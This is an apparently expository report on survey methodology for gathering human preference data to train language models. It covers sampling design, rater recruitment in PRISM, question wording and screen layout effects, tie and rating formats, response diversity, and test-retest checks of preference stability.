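A probability sample isn't always worth its cost. Amaya (2022), in *Alternatives to Probability-Based Surveys Representative of the General Population for Measuring Attitudes*, advises researchers to ask whether the people a sample leaves out are numerous and different enough to change the estimate. The Galápagos Islands, for example, have 0.2% of Ecuador's population. Even if their residents' opinions differed from everyone else's by 50 percentage points, leaving them out would move a national estimate by only 0.1 points. Likewise, a convenience pool may be adequate for judgements on which nearly everyone agrees.

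A company that wants to represent its current users already has a list of account holders, which is something pollsters seldom have for their populations. It could invite a random sample of them to compare a model's answers. This would remove most of the coverage error for that population, but not the error caused by people who ignore the invitation.

### Dividing the sample among groups

In stratified sampling, researchers divide the frame into groups that do not overlap and draw a separate sample from each. Under proportional allocation, they sample the same fraction of every group. In Amaya's example of American states, a sample with 10,000 people from California would include 147 from Wyoming. This suits a national estimate, but the Wyoming sample is too small to give a good estimate for that state. To compare the two states, a researcher might instead sample 1,000 people from each.

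Neyman allocation aims for the most precise overall estimate from a fixed number of people. It takes more people from groups that are large and from groups whose members disagree:

n_h = n × (N_h × σ_h) / (sum of N × σ over all groups)

Here n is the total sample, N_h is the number of people in group h, n_h is the number to sample from it, and σ_h is the standard deviation of its members' answers. For a choice between answers A and B, the standard deviation is 0.5 when people split evenly and zero when they all agree. Suppose one group makes up 80% of users, and 90% of its members prefer A, giving a standard deviation of 0.3. The remaining users split evenly. With 1,000 raters, proportional allocation takes 800 from the large group and 200 from the small one, while Neyman allocation takes 706 and 294.

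In this example, the margin of error for all users falls only slightly, from about ±2.17 to ±2.11 percentage points. The method also requires knowing in advance how much each group disagrees. That varies from one pair of answers to the next, so no single allocation will be best for all the thousands of pairs in a preference dataset. Proportional allocation is a reasonable default when only the overall result matters.

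Neither method guarantees enough raters from a minority. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a proportional sample of 1,000 contains 50 of its members. The margin of error for a group that splits evenly is

1.96 × 0.5 / √50 = 0.139, or about ±14 percentage points

An estimate of 50% would then be compatible with true values from 36% to 64%. Recruiting 300 members of the group reduces the margin to about ±6 points. The minority then makes up 30% of the sample, so researchers restore the population proportions by weighting each of its members by 5/30, or about 0.17, and everyone else by 95/70, or about 1.36.

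However, the weighted sample of 1,000 is only as informative about the whole population as a simple random sample of about 770, so the overall margin of error grows from ±3.1 to ±3.5 points. This loss is worth accepting for anyone who needs to know what the minority thinks. These margins also assume random selection within each group. If the 300 people are volunteers, the true uncertainty is larger by an amount the formula can't estimate.

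### Why a large sample can still be wrong

The *Literary Digest* poll showed that millions of responses do not cure a biased selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed this in an equation that holds exactly for the average of any sample, however researchers obtained it:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. Rho (ρ) is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. It is positive if people who prefer A are more likely to take part.

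The derivation of Meng's formula starts with a marker, R, that equals 1 for each person in the sample and 0 for everyone else in the population. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance of R with the answers, divided by n/N. That covariance is the correlation between R and the answers multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R depends only on n/N. Substituting these quantities gives the formula.

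Consider a country of 250 million adults who split evenly between two answers, and a dataset with choices from 100,000 of them. If ρ is 0.005, the error is

0.005 × √(249,900,000 / 100,000) × 0.5 = 0.125

The dataset would show 62.5% of people preferring A instead of 50%. This error of 12.5 percentage points equals the standard error of a random sample of 16 people.

A correlation of 0.005 reflects a noticeable difference in participation here. Of every 10,000 people who prefer A, 5 take part, compared with 3 of every 10,000 who prefer B. The correlation is tiny only because hardly anyone from either group takes part. If the developer collects a million choices and people keep joining at the same 5 to 3 ratio, the result will still be 62.5% for A. The calculated margin of error will shrink, so the wrong answer will look more certain.

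Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely small, typically about 1/√N, or 0.00006 for a population of 250 million. This cancels the effect of the large population and leaves the standard error of σ/√n. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in surveys before the 2016 presidential election. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400.

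Researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because they would need to know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with that count in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021).

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Recruitment | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
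|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Random invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | Random sample of households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. Highly educated people were overrepresented among its respondents, and its weights did not correct for education or race. But weighting explains only part of the problem, because the Census Bureau's survey corrected for both and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only the variables that the Facebook survey used. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination by 2 percentage points, compared with 11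 for the Facebook survey at about the same time. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than weighting.

The Census Bureau's result shows that probability samples can be biased too. The Bureau selected households at random, but it had contact details for only about 81% of them, and most of the people it invited did not respond. Random invitations offer little protection if the people who accept them are unusual. The bias also grew as vaccination spread, so the two large surveys exaggerated the trend as well as the level. Researchers sometimes use a flawed survey to measure change in the hope that its bias will stay constant, and in this case it did not.

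Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found that the median error was 9.8 points and 29 of the surveys were significantly wrong. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with about 25,000 responses was wrong by 37 points on average, and one with about 2,700 was wrong by 14.

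A developer cannot calculate ρ for preference data, because there is no official count of how many people prefer one chatbot answer to another, as there is for vaccinations. Meng's equation still applies to the share of people who would choose A in a particular pair, which a preference model implicitly estimates, but it does not apply to predictions about individuals. An unrepresentative rater pool is most dangerous on questions where people are evenly split, because σ is largest there. If 98% of people prefer A, σ is only 0.14, and the same correlation produces a much smaller error.

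### How PRISM recruited its participants

PRISM is the most thoroughly documented attempt to recruit a broad rater pool. Kirk and colleagues recruited its 1,500 participants through Prolific in November and December 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, reused PRISM because few datasets link preferences to detailed information about the people who expressed them.

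Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then started conversations with chatbots. Up to four models, from a set of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each later turn. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to the chatbot stage, where they held 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 answers.

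In the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers used Prolific's representative samples, which match simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific required at least 300 people per country for these samples. Elsewhere, the researchers recruited separately in each country with enough eligible workers, balanced the places between world regions, and allowed no more than 100 places per country. Without these limits, the countries with the most active workers would have dominated their regions. Everyone had to speak fluent English and, according to Prolific's records, live in the country of their birth.

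The two representative samples grew from the planned 300 people each to 386 Americans and 341 Britons. Cyberattacks had interrupted some participants, and Prolific gave their places to other people, but many of the original participants then returned to finish. Prolific also reassigns places that are slow to fill, such as those for people over 65, to other groups. It matches each characteristic separately, so a sample could have the right number of women and the right number of older people but too few older women. Kirk and colleagues compared both samples with census data and found that the British one was fairly close. The American one had too many white and middle-aged people, and they could only partly correct for this.

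The rest of PRISM's sample covers the world unevenly. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and almost half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. About 65% were white and 59% had a university degree. Prolific had 6,584 eligible workers in Africa, all of them in South Africa. About 94% of participants born in the Middle East came from Israel. Only 18 participants lived in East Asia, all in Japan or South Korea, and none reported living in India or China. About 99% of the text is in English. PRISM is therefore more useful for comparing Britons with Americans than for learning what people in Asia or Africa prefer.

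Kirk and colleagues used the data to test how much recruitment matters. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American and British samples, let each group choose the model it rated most highly, and measured how much everyone else liked the choice. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a worse model. Groups made up only of men tended to choose models that other people liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people chose models that the population liked slightly more on average than those chosen by representative groups of the same size, but these choices left non-white participants worse off.

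Better recruitment did not produce a consensus. Even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared in an opening round with other models. Some of the differences between regions may be due to chance. Mistral-7b, for example, rose seven places among African participants, but even random groups of 100 people from the whole sample disagreed considerably about the top ten models.

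Participants' motives are a further limitation. Prolific's workers choose which tasks to accept and are paid to finish them. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some participants gave high scores to an offensive model because they thought it would be more entertaining to talk to.

### Checking that the answers come from people

A sample that matches the census can still misrepresent the population if some raters use a chatbot to choose their answers. Suppose that people split evenly between answers A and B, but 4% of raters use a chatbot that always chooses A. A will then receive 52% of the choices. Because chatbots share many habits, such errors could push thousands of comparisons in the same direction. The developer would also be training the preference model partly on another model's preferences while believing they were human.

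There is little evidence about how often this happens. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, recruited 300 people on Prolific in the summer of 2023 and asked them open questions about AI. They discarded 12 responses (4%) because they judged that the respondents had used AI or copied text from the internet.

PRISM's researchers asked participants not to use AI, explained why it would harm the research, and warned that they would not pay anyone who did. One of them then read 100 randomly chosen texts and judged that people had written them all. Even if the reader could recognise AI writing perfectly, finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Automatic detection was not much help. The researchers' software gave one comment an 88.1% chance of being AI-generated, but they were confident a person had written it. Some participants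 also listed "Doing Prolific tests" among their uses for chatbots, which could mean that they had used chatbots to complete studies or that they had taken part in other studies about AI.

These checks are too old to show how common the problem is in 2026, because AI systems have since become much better at writing like people and completing tasks online. They also relied on written answers, so a developer that only records which response raters click on has no text to examine and less chance of noticing the problem. Asking raters to explain some of their choices would provide a little evidence, though a chatbot can write explanations too. Panels that recruit by post have some protection against fake accounts, since each invitation goes to a known address, but they can't stop a genuine member from using a chatbot.

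### Objections to using surveys at all

Tahaei and colleagues, who use surveys themselves, criticized how AI researchers conduct them after reviewing 44 papers that surveyed people about AI. The median number of participants was 607. Fourteen papers claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently, which Tahaei and colleagues say creates an illusion of representation. Thirty-eight reported no pretesting of their materials, and eleven had no author affiliated with the country they studied.

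Tahaei and colleagues are concerned that even official-looking national samples can misrepresent minorities. In the United Kingdom, two sets of survey results put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6%, while results for the majority population showed no such discrepancy. They also note that a survey that asks everyone the same questions may assume Western ideas, and that a survey in English excludes many people. They include their own work in this criticism, because they surveyed six countries in English only.

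Critics also object to how little power participants have. Researchers choose the questions, pay people once, and rarely show them the results. On the planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of public participation, surveys count as consultation, the fourth of eight rungs from the bottom. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have used public surveys to inform their policies, but respondents could not make the companies act on the answers.

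Of these objections, those about sampling and language are mostly arguments for better surveys, and survey researchers have long made them too. A developer can name its target population, report who was missing, translate its materials and test them with local people. Tahaei and colleagues say they do not want to discourage surveys altogether, and suggest combining them with interviews and involving communities in choosing the topics.

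The objection about power is harder to answer. Coyne argues that even a random or representative group of raters has authority only if the developer agrees to follow its judgements. Kirk and colleagues concede that PRISM's participants could not change how any company's model behaved. But abandoning surveys would not give the public any power either. Developers would still need raters and would know less about whose preferences they had missed.

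## Designing the question: wording, order and answer options

Raters' answers depend on the wording of the question, the order in which things appear and the answer options. Survey researchers study these effects by dividing answering into four steps, which Eckman, Plank and Kreuter set out for AI developers. The rater must understand the question and the possible answers (comprehension), search their memory for relevant information (retrieval), combine that information into an answer (integration) and fit the answer to one of the options (mapping).

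Suppose a rater must choose the more helpful of two replies to someone who wants to quit a job. The rater first decides what "helpful" means here, then reads both replies and recalls anything relevant, such as how notice periods work. If one reply is kinder and the other more accurate, the rater has to weigh kindness against accuracy. Finally, the rater must answer A or B, which is awkward if they think both replies are bad.

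Comparing every pair of replies carefully is tiring. Survey respondents often settle for an answer that is good enough, which researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies have found that people don't read every option in "tick all that apply" questions, and they take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. Some agree with every statement or choose the same position on the screen every time. Others learn that answering "yes" brings up more questions, and start answering "no". A rater could similarly pick the longer reply without checking its facts, or report no problems with a reply to avoid having to explain them.

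### Vague words and long instructions

Even a criterion that sounds clear can mean different things to different people. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found that 49% of the people they studied asked for truthfulness but defined it differently. If two raters have to choose the more truthful answer, one might therefore penalise any false statement, while the other objects to an answer that sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

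Longer instructions can narrow a term's meaning, but only if raters read them. Survey respondents tend to skip instructions and ignore links to definitions, especially when they think they already understand the term, which is a particular risk with an everyday word like "helpful". Eckman and colleagues recommend putting any necessary definition in the question itself and writing for a reading age of about 14. They note that InstructGPT's labelling screen kept extra information on three questions behind links or in pop-up text. Examples in the instructions can also mislead. When a survey question lists only common examples, people tend to forget less common cases, and raters sometimes rely too heavily on examples in the same way.

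D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, object to such instructions for a different reason. They argue that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the data reflect a narrow standard. This objection is strong if a developer claims to measure the public's preferences, but weaker if the developer openly wants raters to apply a policy, since detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment.

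Small changes in wording can affect answers even when everybody understands the words. Asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television gets different answers from asking whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual questions, partly because people often form an opinion only when asked.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change how people judged two short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple computer game. A rater could favour the path that had collected more points so far or the one that showed better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the intended criterion, but the effect was statistically significant only for some criteria and versions of the game. Training people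 to apply a criterion worked better, at least within the same game. In a new game, training in the easier criterion still had an effect, but training in the harder one did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people trained in the harder criterion reported more trouble focusing.

These results apply only indirectly to chatbots, because they concern sequences of moves, in which the points earned so far may not reflect how good the decisions were, while most raters of language models compare single replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train an AI system, because they wanted to teach it particular norms. Telling raters how their answers will be used may therefore change how they answer.

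### The layout of the screen

The best evidence that layout affects a trained model comes from the early experiment mentioned above on splitting a crowded labelling screen. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 Americans on Prolific to label 3,000 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. Everyone saw the same definitions and labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version.

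The table shows the share of labels that marked a tweet as offensive or hateful, and how well the resulting models predicted labels from all five versions combined. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

| Version of the task | Offensive | Hateful | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
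| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| E: all tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as one would expect if people stop thinking after their first click. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. In versions D and E, people flagged fewer tweets for whichever question came second, which could be due to fatigue. The effects on the models were smaller, at most 3 percentage points. Models also did no better on labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from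 other versions, so each layout did not simply teach its model a separate standard.

An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) also found that layout mattered. Its raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hateful when they judged hate speech first and 39.3% when they judged it second. In Kern and colleagues' two-screen versions, the corresponding difference was only 1.4 points. Raters using a single screen also labelled more tweets offensive than those using two screens in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but fewer in Kern and colleagues'. A developer can expect layout to affect the labels, but can't rely on either experiment to predict how.

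The tweets a person has already seen can also affect how they judge the next one. After a very hateful post, the next may seem mild, which psychologists call a contrast effect. In an assimilation effect, the second judgement moves towards the first. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found both effects in three datasets. Beck and colleagues (2024) found that people flagged fewer tweets as a session went on, although their experiment couldn't show whether boredom, practice or contrast was responsible. Comparing two chatbot answers may be less vulnerable to these effects than scoring one, since earlier items can affect the rater's view of both answers.

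Researchers know less about layout in preference data. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how subtle changes affect raters. There is some evidence on response position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Raters may favour whatever they read last, or stronger models could have written more of the second responses. Assigning positions at random would have ruled out the second explanation.

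*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, tested the effect of position more directly by repeating 10% of the comparisons with the two responses swapped. People's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Position therefore seems to have a small effect on people, though it can still decide a close comparison.

AI judges vary much more in how consistent they are. The one in *PARIKSHA* was about as consistent as the human raters, but *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports far worse results for four others. Each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. The most consistent judge chose the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 24% of pairs. The least consistent did so in 53%. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges should run every comparison in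 both orders.

### Ties, middle options and "don't know"

Offering a middle option can greatly change how divided a population appears. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American polls about AI, all based on probability samples. In Pew's poll, 52% of people were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. In Quinnipiac's, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's poll and 62% in Quinnipiac's.

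The middle option may explain much of this gap, if many of the people who choose it lean towards optimism when pressed. But Pew asked an online panel about feelings in June, while Quinnipiac asked people about consequences by telephone in March, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the middle option. All five polls found more negative than positive views, so that conclusion is much safer than any single percentage.

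Preference tasks raise the same problem when two responses seem equally good. Wang and colleagues gave their raters no "equal" option, to discourage neutral answers and make people look for small differences. Raters chose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for one response, or said that neither was valid. Ties still appeared when the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and rounded the result. They discarded the 22% of pairs where the result was zero. If two raters slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second, for example, the average would round to zero and the majority's preference would be lost.

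They also removed pairs on which even the three most similar judgements were far apart. After both steps, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Discarding disagreements is bound to increase agreement, so this rise is not good evidence that the remaining judgements are more reliable.

If raters can answer "equal", developers often discard those answers before training. They can instead count each tie as half a choice for each response. If 30 of 100 raters choose A, 20 choose B and 50 say "equal", discarding the ties gives A 60% of the choices, while splitting them gives A 55%. Using the penalties from the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the penalty for a tie is (0.31 + 1.31) / 2 = 0.81 when the responses' scores differ by 1, but only 0.69 when the scores are the same, so training on ties brings the scores closer together.

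Raters also differ in how readily they declare a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compared ways to collect experts' aesthetic judgements, found that some experts never declared a tie, while one did in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but those experts may have been more willing to admit that they saw no difference.

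"Don't know" means that the rater can't judge. Some survey researchers worry that it offers an easy way out, while others think that removing it forces people to invent an opinion. When Beck and colleagues (2022) offered it to half of their raters, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. For preference data, it seems sensible to offer "don't know" separately from "equal" and "both are bad". Raters need the "both are bad" option because a choice between two bad answers can look like approval of one. In *PARIKSHA*, people still picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they had marked both responses as containing made-up information.

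### Choosing, ranking or rating

Developers can ask raters to choose between two responses, rank several or give each one a score.

| Format | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Raters don't need to share a scale | It doesn't show whether either response is good |
| Ranking | Ranking four responses gives six comparisons | Raters must keep several long texts in mind |
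| Rating | It shows how good a response is and how large the gaps are | People use the same scale differently |

The aesthetics experiment shows how differently experts can use the same rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Extreme scores made up 10% of one expert's ratings and 81% of another's. The experts agreed more closely when they made pairwise choices.

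The formats can also lead to different conclusions about the same responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise choices. They then treated the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. The results differed between formats in 58% of 500 comparisons by people. This overstates how often the results were contradictory, because giving two responses equal scores but choosing one of them in the pairwise format counted as a disagreement. Some disagreement would have occurred even within one format, since a fourth person's pairwise choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time.

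Wang and colleagues found a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness scores and the strength of raters' preference between them. But their raters scored both responses and then compared them in the same task, which encourages consistency, and averaging several judgements removed some random variation. The choices still added detail, because when two responses had the same score, raters showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

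Their data also allowed a fair comparison of preference models trained on each format. On RewardBench, a public test of preference models, a model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% and one trained on simple choices reached 91.5%. The choice-trained model's result rose to 92.7% when a "much better" judgement counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. A model trained first on scores and then on these weighted choices reached 93.7%. These results suggest that it is worth recording how strongly a rater prefers an answer, but the differences are small and come from one test, so they don't establish that scores are better than choices.

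The format of the final test can matter as much as the format of the training data. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that each used a preference model to select the best of several answers. One preference model learned from scores given by GPT-3.5 and the other from choices it made. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the choice-based system led the original model by 11.2 points and the score-based system led it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer that tests only with the format it trained on may therefore overstate its improvement.

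### The responses are part of the question

A survey can't reveal support for an option it doesn't offer. In a preference task, the options are the responses, and a language model usually writes them. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, their choices can't reveal that difference.

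*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Participants chose between replies to everyday prompts, including replies written to contrast traditional or religious values with secular ones, and "survival" values (economic and physical security) with personal autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models replying in English almost always favoured secular values and autonomy. Their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

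Developers normally obtain candidates by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words, which changes the phrasing more than the values. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four candidates produced this way included a traditional reply, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. The researchers instead made the candidates negatively correlated, meaning that including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They had one model write all four replies together, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't mention any particular value.

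The researchers then tested whether models could learn each set of values from the two kinds of candidates. The fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time when trained on negatively correlated candidates, but only about as often as chance when trained on ordinary ones, even those that PRISM had collected from 21 different models.

An AI judge chose the preferred replies in this test and also assessed the trained models. The gains therefore show that a model can learn from differences among the new candidates, but not how much real users would benefit. The comparison between the two kinds of candidates is still convincing because the same judge was used for both. It also implies that PRISM's careful recruitment could not fully make up for candidates that were too alike.

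Community Alignment uses the new method with human raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. For each opening prompt, raters chose among three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary reply. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single question.

### Asking for the criteria behind a ranking

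Offering more varied answers still doesn't show why people choose one over another. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people for their reasons directly. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts from an earlier OpenAI study of public input. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, people wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials, and opposed any hint that poorer people are lazy.

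The full version of the dataset has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If a participant writes a criterion and rates it 8, and nobody else sees it, its weight is 8 × 1 = 8. The formula therefore gives one person's strong opinion a lot of influence.

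To validate the criteria, OpenAI recruited 982 people, 297 of them new, and gave each person up to 20 prompts from a set of 140. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt: the one that the original participants had ranked highest and two rewritten versions of it. Individual participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, for about 75% of pairs with the full version of the criteria and 76% with the shorter one. Larger differences in score predicted people's choices more reliably.

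This is good evidence that the criteria capture something people care about, but not that they fully explain people's choices. People may also give reasons that sound respectable instead of those that influenced them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria could have anchored participants' answers. Survey researchers have seen a similar problem when they show people their answer from a previous survey, because many just confirm it. Asking people for their own criteria before showing them any others would reduce this risk but would take more effort.

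### Testing a question before using it

A developer can find many problems cheaply through cognitive interviews, in which a few people try the task and explain how they understood it. An interviewer might ask them to put "Which answer is more helpful?" into their own words. If several take it to mean "Which answer is more polite?", the question needs rewriting. Interviews show why people misunderstand a question but involve too few people to show how common the misunderstanding is.

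The next step is a pilot with a small group of raters under real conditions. It shows how long the task takes, how many people skip items and how often they choose "don't know" or "equal". The developer should randomise the order of the pairs, and of the two responses within each pair, for each rater. This prevents one order from influencing everybody in the same way, though it doesn't remove order effects. Randomising the order of the pairs conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item according to what would most help the model.

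Recording how long raters spend on each screen and whether they change their answers can help identify shortcuts. Someone who chooses between two 400-word replies in five seconds hasn't read them. In surveys, messages asking fast respondents to slow down have worked without making them quit. Developers should tell raters about this monitoring, because it raises privacy concerns.

To compare two wordings, survey researchers use a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns each person to one of them. Suppose a developer shows everyone the same two answers. Half the raters see "Which answer is more helpful?" and half see "Which answer would you rather receive?" The developer wants to be able to detect a difference if 52% choose the cautious answer under the first wording and 58% under the second. The number of raters needed for each wording is approximately

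n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as 80% power. Here p₁ is 0.52 and p₂ is 0.58, so

n = 7.84 × (0.2496 + 0.2436) / 0.0036 ≈ 1,070

The experiment needs about 2,140 raters altogether. Detecting a difference half as large, between 52% and 55%, would take about 4,330 raters per wording. A pilot with 50 people can reveal a confusing button, but it is far too small to detect either difference.

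Having each rater judge many pairs reduces the number of raters needed, but not in proportion, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges m pairs and the correlation between a rater's judgements is c, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. With 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the developer needs about 2,100 judgements per wording, or 105 raters. The result would be the average effect across those pairs, even though a wording that matters for medical advice may make no difference for recipes.

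A split-ballot experiment can't show which wording is better. If the interviews suggest that people understood only one of the questions as intended, the developer should use that one. If both are reasonable, the developer can keep randomly assigning each rater one of them and record which one they saw, so that the trained model does not depend entirely on an arbitrary choice of words.

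## Testing whether the answers express stable preferences

Even a well-tested question gets answers from people who have no opinion on it. A rater paid to choose between two replies will choose one, and the dataset records that choice as a preference even if the rater had none. Before training on these choices, a developer can check whether raters would make the same choices again and whether they all understood the question in the same way.

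### No opinion, a new opinion or a different question

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions had little connection to the answers they had given months earlier. Many seemed to have no stable attitude to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. One PRISM participant scored a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and may also have been giving non-attitudes.

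The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. Another PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply looks balanced to someone thinking about fairness and evasive to someone who wants an answer. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information. If a rater would choose answer A in 75% of settings, the choices are a reasonable record of a weak preference.

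A third problem is that a question may lack measurement invariance, meaning that it doesn't measure the same thing in every group. One group of raters might take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both groups may have firm preferences and answer consistently, so a consistency check won't reveal that they are judging different qualities.

### Asking the same question twice

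The simplest check for the first two problems is a test-retest comparison, in which the same person judges the same item again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, included a small one. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 59% of the time when they had originally found one response only slightly better, and 74% of the time in the other comparisons. The researchers then used only the "much better" judgements to test their models.

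Very different explanations fit the overall figure. If people had a weak preference in every pair and followed it 80% of the time, ignoring ties, their two answers would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they had a firm preference in 36% of pairs and guessed in the rest, the probability would also be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Distinguishing widespread weak preferences from a mixture of firm opinions and non-attitudes requires several repeats rather than one, because the firm answers would never change.

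The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Reversing the order makes a repeat harder to recognise, but a changed answer could then be due to the responses' positions rather than an unstable preference. The raters also judged pairs of identical responses, which expose people who aren't reading.

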